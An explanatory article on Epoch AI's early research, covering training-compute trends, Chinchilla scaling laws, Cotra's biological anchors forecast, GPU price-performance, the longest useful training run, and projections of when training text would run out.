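# Epoch AI in the second half of 2022: data limits, hardware trends and algorithmic progress

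## How Epoch began and what it set out to measure

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. It started in April 2022 as Epoch. Around its launch and in the next six months, its researchers estimated how quickly computing gets cheaper, when developers might run out of text and images for training, and how quickly training methods improve. They also began work on models of when very advanced AI would arrive and how fast the change would be.

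Seven people founded Epoch and announced it in June 2022: Jaime Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Between them they had backgrounds in machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics and engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the work began in 2021 with volunteers who collected data on AI models. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla traced it to frustration during a PhD at finding very little systematic analysis after OpenAI's 2018 post on AI and computing power. Sevilla and Villalobos therefore started a list of about a hundred important machine learning papers and noted the size of each model and the resources that went into it.

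Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, funded Epoch under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The foundation's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1,960,000 made in June 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor, lending the new group its legal and administrative structure. By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the group had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts. It has grown a good deal since then, and raised more than ten million dollars in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026).

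When Epoch AI launched, it announced that its mission was to clarify when and how developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. The founders thought grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers all needed an answer. They planned to collect data on past trends in machine learning and use it in quantitative forecasting models, which would in turn help them decide which trends to measure more closely.

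### The database of notable models

Epoch's basic tool is a database with one entry per AI model. An entry can record the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), the amount of training data and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, drew on 238 such models and gave the rules for inclusion. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or a role in an important product such as a major search engine. These rules favour famous and record-setting systems, so a trend fitted to the database describes prominent models and may not hold for ordinary ones.

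In that July 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues found many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters or more than 70 billion, but few in between. They suspected that training models beyond 20 billion parameters required more expensive ways of splitting the work across machines, and that researchers had gone straight to very large models to outdo OpenAI's GPT-3. They were not highly confident that these were the main causes.

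A model's training compute is harder to establish than its size, which researchers can usually work out from its published design. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Developers often leave the total out of their papers, so Epoch's staff do what Sevilla called detective work, finding out which chips a developer used and for how long, then calculating the total from that.

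These estimates can involve a lot of guesswork. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch's staff made one estimate from the hardware Google probably had and another by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they knew. The two roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sevilla warned that the figure could be off by a factor of five. An error that large would ruin a comparison between two rival models, but it matters much less for a trend that spans many factors of ten.

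Epoch's researchers measure such trends in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so an increase of three OOMs is a thousandfold increase. Growth rates in OOMs are convenient because they add when two quantities are multiplied, and they convert easily into doubling times. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs, so something that grows by 0.3 OOMs a year doubles every year, and something that grows by 0.6 OOMs a year doubles every six months and quadruples in a year.

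*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the group's name, assembled training compute figures in these units for 123 milestone systems. It found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, compute doubled about every six months. A separate group of very large models appeared from late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues were not confident that these models formed a real category, since they had only 16 of them to fit the trend. Still, the paper revised a 2018 OpenAI analysis that had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from just 15 systems.

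### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

Counting training operations is useful for forecasting because scaling laws relate compute to a model's performance. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, called its loss, from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, and developers concluded from them that they should use extra compute mostly to train larger models. Many of the large language models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

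Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice in March 2022, a month before Epoch's founding. Their question was how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data so as to get the lowest loss, which is the problem of compute-optimal training. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

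L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text isn't fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the model size with C fixed means halving the data.

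At the best split, a small proportional shift from data to size lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, so αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α + β) and the best D as C to the power α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, the best model size and dataset size both grow with the square root of compute.

That is close to what the experiments showed. The fitted formula gave a power of 0.54 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the power in two ways that did not rely on the formula. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. In the other, they set nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the lowest loss, which gave 0.51. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times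 as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Under the new result, model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to how the earlier team had adjusted the learning rate, which made shorter training runs look worse than they needed to be.

DeepMind had trained its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test the prediction, the team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a new model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

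Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, so the exact exponents are less certain than they first appeared. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more data than the rule prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

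The square root was the important part for forecasting because a developer needs about ten times as much data to use a hundred times as much compute well. In its data paper, Epoch examined whether that much text would exist.

### The recipe: biological anchors

Epoch's founders could supply data for an existing forecasting method. Ajeya Cotra (2020) had described it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that would later fund Epoch. The method treats compute as the main obstacle to transformative AI (TAI). A forecaster first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, then projects how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, and finally looks for the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

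Nobody knows the first figure, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Each "biological anchor" is a different guess at which computation in nature corresponds to training an AI. Epoch AI published an explainer of the report by Anson Ho in 2022, from which these central estimates and weights come:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
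| Neural network, short horizon | A network comparable to the brain, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with 1,000 to 1 million seconds per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with 1 million to 1 billion seconds per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
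| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, Cotra multiplied three quantities: the operations the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped, and the number of such rounds of feedback, which rises with the number of parameters. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for the second quantity, the "effective horizon length", and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research project might have to wait months.

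To project when a training run would become affordable, Cotra assumed three trends. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, described the forecast date as the point when AI companies can afford the training run. In 2021, training a model larger than the human brain on the hardest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra considered a range of possible compute requirements, so the forecast was also a range, giving transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before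 2100.

Forecasters usually combine the three trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. In an invented example, spending on the largest training run doubles each year, and price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, grows 1.3-fold. If the hardware runs for the same length of time, training compute grows 2 × 1.3 = 2.6-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles each year, so that each operation achieves what two did a year earlier, effective compute grows 2.6 × 2 = 5.2-fold a year. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling roughly every five months.

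Suppose that the largest run today uses 10²⁴ FLOP and that transformative AI needs 10³¹ FLOP with today's algorithms. The gap is seven orders of magnitude and closes in about ten years. If the requirement is ten thousand times higher, at 10³⁵ FLOP, the gap closes only five or six years later. If the requirement stays at 10³¹ FLOP but algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year instead of doubling, the wait rises from ten years to 13. A ten-thousand-fold error in a brain-based estimate of the requirement and a modest error in a yearly growth rate can therefore move the date by comparable amounts.

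Critics could reject the method's first step, which treats compute as the main bottleneck. Karnofsky conceded that it might not be, since developers also need skilled researchers and a way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at a task as slow as scientific research. He still thought the method more likely to put the date too late than too early, because someone might find a much more efficient route than brute-force training.

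The growth rates in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* were a weakness that measurement could fix. When posting the draft online, Cotra warned that many inputs were not settled. Most of the effort had gone into the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints Cotra's admission: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The estimate of that trend relied mainly on one study of image-recognition models. Epoch's GPU reports measured price-performance, its algorithms paper measured gains in efficiency, and its takeoff model extended the method to the period after AI begins to take over human work.

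## GPU prices, the limits of chips and the longest useful training run

### The price of computing from 2006 to 2021

Developers train nearly all large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Around Epoch's launch in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI measured how quickly GPUs become better value. They merged two existing datasets and removed duplicates, which left 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They dropped older GPUs because these were not yet designed for general computing and most had no published speed.

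They calculated each GPU's price-performance from its peak speed in 32-bit precision (FP32), in which the chip stores every number in 32 bits. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result:

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

The slope b, the growth rate, was estimated at 0.122 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years) and improved tenfold in about eight years.

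The doubling time varied with the choice of GPUs. It was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train milestone AI systems, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the best-value GPUs in each month, 57 in all.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, very close to what Cotra had assumed, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible. They suspected that the trend was faster among machine learning GPUs partly because early researchers had used middling GPUs and later ones bought the best available, so the GPUs in use improved faster than the GPUs on sale. The machine learning sample also had only 26 GPU models, so its interval was wide enough to include the overall figure.

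Moore's law, if one applies it to speed, implies a doubling every two years. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is much more optimistic: in its original wording, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Both concern performance and ignore price, so they are only rough comparisons. Earlier estimates of price-performance itself disagreed widely. The Median Group, a research organisation, had found a doubling time of 1.5 years in 2018, and Asya Bergal had found 4.4 years in 2019. Over a decade, such differences become very large:

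| Trend | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
| Best-value GPUs each month | 2.95 years | 10-fold |
| Moore's law (speed) | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Huang's law (speed) | 1.08 years | 625-fold |
| Median Group, 2018 | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
| Bergal, 2019 (32-bit) | 4.4 years | 5-fold |

Bergal had also found a doubling time of 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit calculation, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu discounted because it rested on nine data points. Their own 16-bit sample of 91 GPUs gave 2.3 years, with an interval from 1.69 to 3.62. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 32-bit result, so they used the 32-bit data, of which they had far more. One of the two later regretted not stressing the limits of that choice. Modern AI training relies on lower precision and on tensor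 cores, chip components built to multiply matrices, and 32-bit speeds reflect neither.

### Why a training run can start too early

If chips keep getting cheaper, a developer who starts training today is stuck with worse hardware than one who waits. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out in August 2022 how long it makes sense to train. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget who must finish by time T, and who buys all the chips on the day the run starts, S. If price-performance starts at H₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, each dollar buys this much training compute:

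F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

The total computation a dollar buys is the speed it buys on the starting date S, multiplied by the time left until the end date T. If speed per dollar grows at rate g, postponing the start by a short time δ raises the speed by a fraction gδ but shortens the run by a fraction δ/(T − S). Waiting therefore increases the total computation as long as g is greater than 1/(T − S). The two effects cancel when T − S = 1/g, which is the best length for the run.

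A doubling time of 2.46 years corresponds to g = ln 2/2.46 = 0.281, so the best length for a training run is 1/g, or about 3.6 years. If the deadline is ten years away, a developer who starts at once gets ten years of computation from today's chips. One who waits 6.4 years can buy chips that do about six times as much computation for the same money, and running those for 3.6 years equals nearly 22 years of computation on today's chips.

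Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer who starts later can use a training method that gets more from each operation. The growth rates for hardware and algorithms add, so the longest useful run becomes 1 divided by their sum. Sevilla and colleagues took algorithmic progress to be 1.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.541, from an OpenAI study of image recognition. This shortened the longest useful run to 1/(0.281 + 0.541) = 1.22 years, or about 15 months.

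Budgets were growing as well, about 2.8-fold a year. For a developer who can spend more by waiting, that rate belongs in the sum too, and the limit drops to 6.5 months. (An error in the original calculation had put it at 2.5 months, which Epoch corrected in 2023.)

Developers don't have to keep the same chips throughout a run. They can save a half-trained model and continue on new hardware. With a fixed budget, this doesn't change the calculation, because the developer does best to spend everything at the single moment when it buys the most computing before the deadline. With a growing budget, the developer can start early and add better chips as money arrives. It then has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, so the limit returns to the 3.6 years set by hardware alone.

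Algorithms are harder to replace midway through a run because the basic recipe is mostly fixed at the start. In May 2026, Epoch added a case that combines upgrades, growing budgets and better algorithms, and found a limit of 10.2 months. The limit is 15 months for a developer who buys all its chips at the start. It is shorter in the combined case because much of the computing comes from chips bought late in the run. Starting later loses little of that computing, while a better algorithm makes all of it more productive. The argument would weaken if developers learned to carry a partly trained model over to a new method.

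Sevilla and colleagues thought their limits were probably too high. Uncertainty about the future discourages long commitments, and hardware breaks. Meta's engineers could not train their OPT model on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. Renting chips also favours shorter runs, because a developer can wait until just before the deadline and then rent many at once. That works only if the run needs a small share of the chips available for rent, which is unlikely for the largest models.

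Another objection is that real developers seldom have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues replied that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that the largest model in any given quarter should come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. Competition would then limit the length of runs even if no laboratory calculated the limit.

A student working with Epoch's researchers tested the model in 2023 against 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, by then 5.4 months. The runs fit the reasoning behind the limits much less well. On average, developers had used GPUs released two and a half years earlier and got about half the price-performance they could have had. Longer runs also didn't use worse chips than shorter runs begun in the same year, although the model implies they should.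 New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so someone planning a run of a few months rarely has to choose between generations. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they could not predict hardware improvements well enough to plan around them.

The formula therefore doesn't describe well how developers decide how long to train. A member of Epoch's staff later granted that they mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold. That seems reasonable, since a two-year run would be out of date by the end even if the company ignored the formula.

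Epoch AI updated the inputs in 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, the longest useful training run is 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch left out growing budgets, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. The training time of the largest language models had been growing by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

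Longer training runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

### Where smaller transistors run out

Both calculations assume that hardware keeps improving at a steady rate. In December 2022, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch's researchers estimated when that might stop for chips of the current kind. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and narrowed 21 features of a chip down to two that could account for almost all the differences in speed. These were the number of cores, which are the units that calculate in parallel, and the size of the transistors. The fitted relationship was:

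log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(transistor size in nanometres)

The minus sign means that smaller transistors make a faster chip. Historically, the number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years and transistor size had halved every 4.8 years. Under the formula, those trends imply that speed doubles about every 2.4 years and that about 80% of the gain comes from the number of cores. But smaller transistors make room for more cores, so the 80% is not a reliable measure of what cores contribute by themselves.

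The researchers then set a limit on how small each feature could get. A silicon atom is about 0.43 nanometres across, and the thinnest part of an experimental transistor built in 2020 measured about 0.7 nanometres, so they treated 0.7 as a hard boundary. Heat, or electrons leaking through very thin barriers, might stop the shrinking sooner, so the researchers allowed for a range of possible limits, mostly below 3 nanometres.

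After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors in each. The smallest number of transistors per core in the data was 600,000, and the GPUs used for machine learning had at least about 2.5 million. The researchers guessed that the lowest workable number was around or between these figures.

They then simulated a thousand possible futures for the fastest GPUs. In each one, progress slows when transistors reach their minimum size (median date 2030) and stops when cores reach theirs (median date 2033). The model predicted that speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit precision. That is only 5 to 50 times the speed of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020. Cotra's forecast had allowed for a millionfold fall in the price of computing, although it counted specialised chips and cheaper manufacturing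 as well as smaller transistors.

The model leaves out tensor cores, three-dimensional chip designs and different technologies such as quantum computing, and it assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. Its measure of transistor size is also weak, because manufacturers report a "process size", such as 5 nanometres, that no longer corresponds to any particular part of a transistor. Epoch's researchers found that process size had closely followed the real dimensions in the past, but the number of transistors per square millimetre would have been a better basis for a forecast about physical limits.

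Some chips have already reached the predicted range. AMD launched its MI455X in July 2026 with a peak 32-bit speed of 3.15 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is twice as fast as the previous model, the MI355X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The same article gives Nvidia's rival Rubin chip a speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ without its matrix units. AMD had passed 10¹⁴ by 2023, and Epoch AI's table of chip speeds lists a Chinese chip, Biren's BR100, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in August 2022, before the forecast came out.

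These speeds don't refute the forecast, because its dates for the end of growth haven't arrived yet. They are also hard to compare with a model that assumes GPUs of a fixed size. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* describes a product that combines eight separate pieces of silicon for computing. Each supplies about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly as much as Nvidia's entire RTX 3090 Ti did in early 2022. Manufacturers can evidently get around a limit on the single chip by putting several in one package, but this improves price-performance less, since the buyer pays for the extra silicon.

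The 32-bit measure has also become less relevant to AI. With its matrix units, the MI455X is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32 bits, and 128 times as fast at 4 bits. If ordinary 32-bit speed plateaus, AI training could be largely unaffected as long as designers keep improving the parts of the chip that training uses.

Epoch AI's report also seems to set the eventual limit on price-performance too high, at 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. A chip that runs at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² to 10²³ operations, so this appears to be the figure for a whole GPU, before dividing by its price. At $10,000 a chip, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. The best 32-bit value in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, for a consumer graphics card over two years of use.

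### The price trend in 2026

Most later estimates of price-performance growth are higher than the 2022 estimate. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia models released from 2007 to 2025 and estimates price-performance growth of 41% a year for 16-bit calculations and 31% for 32-bit.

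| Estimate | Chips | Measure of speed | Growth per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 32% a year | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips | 32-bit | 39% a year | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, with tensor cores | 31% a year | 2.5 years |
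| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with tensor cores | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for precision | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

Precision explains part of the spread. Epoch AI found in 2023 that switching a chip from ordinary 32-bit calculation to 16-bit calculation on tensor cores made it about eight times as fast on average, and going down to 4 bits made it about 18 times as fast. Precision can also change which chip offers the best value. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the best value at 32 bits, but at 4 bits Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better.

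Such gains speed up the trend while chip designers adopt a new format, but they can't go on forever, because a number needs at least one bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize recent versions of Huang's law on these grounds. In 2024, Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain over eight years by comparing 16-bit speed on an old chip with 4-bit speed on a new one. The new chip's figure also included the gain from a feature that skips zeros in the data, which can double the speed. Narrower numbers and skipped zeros together account for roughly an eightfold gain.

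Epoch AI's 2026 estimate accounts for differences in precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the precision gets the same score, so the 49% figure doesn't come simply from using lower precision.

The results also depend on which price is used. Epoch used the chip's purchase price, adjusted for inflation, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices without adjusting for inflation and had to exclude about a third of their GPUs because they lacked prices for them. Nvidia no longer publishes official prices for its top products, and large customers negotiate their own. For another comparison, Epoch divided the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight to include the equipment that connects the chips. Purchase prices also leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World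 in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes.

Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes them look cheap beside Nvidia's chips, whose prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. Nvidia received most of the spending, so its prices largely determine the average.

Finally, the choice of chips and years affects the result. The 2022 dataset included GPUs of every kind and gave little-used models the same weight as bestsellers. The 2026 estimate is based on what companies bought, but it covers only three years, in which growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to a single changeover could easily be misleading, but a comparison over a longer period gives it some support. Nvidia's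 GB300 from 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out at around 49% a year.

If GPU value for money grows 49% a year, it improves 54-fold over ten years, compared with 17-fold on the 2022 trend, a difference of about half an order of magnitude. That is small compared with the growth of training compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Better value for money contributes about 0.17 orders of magnitude of that, and most of the rest comes from higher spending and longer runs. The faster hardware trend also makes little difference to the longest useful training run, because algorithms improve much faster than hardware, at threefold a year. Using 1.49 instead of 1.35 in the 2025 calculation lowers the limit from 8.6 months to eight.

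## Whether training data would run out

Cheaper chips let developers afford more training compute, but under the Chinchilla result they also need more text to use it well. In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist discussed this in "chinchilla's wild implications", a post on the forum LessWrong. According to Epoch AI's later description, the post used the fitted Chinchilla formula to suggest that developers might be running out of text for larger models.

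With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the limited size of DeepMind's Gopher added about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training data added about 0.25. Making Gopher infinitely large but training it on the same text would therefore reduce its loss by only about 0.05, and it would still do slightly worse than the much smaller Chinchilla. The fitted values are uncertain, so this close comparison is not very reliable. Large improvements would require more text, but nobody had a good estimate of how much there was.

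In September 2022, Epoch's researchers reported on the training data of more than 200 notable models, counting the words or images each model saw and ignoring repeats. Language datasets had doubled in size every 15.8 months and image datasets every 41.5 months. The largest text dataset held about 2 trillion words and the largest image dataset 3 billion images. Two months later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared this growth with the amount of data in the world.

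### Projecting demand and supply

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. The first continued the historical trend. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) warned in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch's summary of the paper, that this was likely to mislead because an unusually fast rise in compute had driven past growth. They therefore also used Epoch's forecast of the compute that developers could afford to calculate the compute-optimal dataset size for each future year.

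By that standard, developers were already using too little text. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Google's PaLM, from April 2022, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size for that much compute is about 2.9 trillion tokens, or 2.3 trillion words. Google used about 0.6 trillion words.

The researchers modelled supply by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by the amount of text an average user writes in a year, then adding up the yearly totals. They took population from United Nations projections, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and held output per user constant. The stock therefore grows more slowly once most people are online. A curve of this shape fitted monthly Reddit submissions better than exponential growth did.

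Output per user was largely a guess, at 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. Someone who sends five ten-word messages a day already writes almost 20,000. The researchers compared the result with four other estimates:

| Estimate | Basis | Stock in 2022 (words, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 5,000 to 20,000 words per person per day, of which digital devices process 0.5% to 50% | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
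| Internet users | 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs, assumed to make up 5% to 40% of the internet | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Indexed websites | Tens of billions of sites with 500 to 50,000 words each | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Common Crawl | 8 to 44 trillion new words a year in a public archive of web pages | 10¹⁴ |

The highest estimate was more than a thousand times the lowest, and the combined range ran from 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ words. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that one very well-funded company, such as Google, might have about 10¹⁴ words, and that all the large technology companies together have 10¹⁵. They wrote that collecting 10¹⁶ would take a global effort over several years and would include people's text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

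Most of this text is poor training material. The researchers defined "high-quality" text as the kinds developers already used, mainly books, scientific papers, code and filtered web pages. They estimated that there were 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digital books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of code. The appendix includes a caveat about one input, the number of books published each year: "But I don't trust this estimate." The middles of the three ranges add up to about 3 trillion words. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in existing datasets, which implies a total of 6 to 10 trillion words. The full calculation gave 9 trillion, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest dataset of 2022 was already more than a fifth the size of the 9 trillion estimate.

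### The dates and how the press reported them

These are the years in which projected demand overtook the projected stock, with 90% intervals. A date of 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| Stock | If past growth continues | If training is compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
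| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The projected dates for running out of image data are the least reliable, because Villalobos and colleagues spent less time on the image model and considered its estimate of the stock a lower bound.

The paper's dates for running out of high-quality text are earlier than its main figures imply. For demand to grow from 2 trillion words to the full stock of 9 trillion takes 2.17 doublings, or 2.9 years at 15.8 months each. Counting from October 2022, the stock runs out in late summer 2025, at the very end of the paper's interval and about a year after its median. Faster growth within the measured uncertainty brings the date forward only to early 2025. For the stock to run out in mid-2024, demand would have to start at nearly 4 trillion words, or the stock would have to be close to its lower limit of 4.6 trillion. The simulation must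 have combined its inputs in a way that isn't clear from the headline numbers. Elsewhere the paper puts exhaustion between 2023 and 2027, which fits the simple calculation better.

The researchers wrote that their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in using and producing data would continue and that nobody would make major advances in data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. They thought such advances were likely if data became scarce, because unlabelled data had never been in short supply and few people had tried to use less of it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, had already improved data efficiency dramatically in another field. Developers had also begun to train language models on synthetic data, which is text written by AI models, and might learn to pick out the good parts of low-quality sources. Epoch's own study of image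 recognition, a month after this paper, found that better algorithms had mostly reduced the need for compute rather than data.

Members of Epoch's staff pooled their guesses and gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This estimate is much less alarming than the table and a better guide to what they believed.

Journalists mostly reported the dates. Xu, in *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*, wrote in MIT Technology Review that the usual kinds of text might run out "as early as 2026", but in the paper 2026 was the late end of the range and the central estimate was 2024. Ausick (2022), in *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil*, compared the forecast with an estimate that the world's oil would last until 2052. That article and *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a newsletter article, did give the paper's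 ranges. Stanford's annual AI Index repeated the forecast in 2024, and Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, called the timeline worrying.

### The 2024 revision

In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues published a heavily revised version of the paper. It forecast that developers would be using all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

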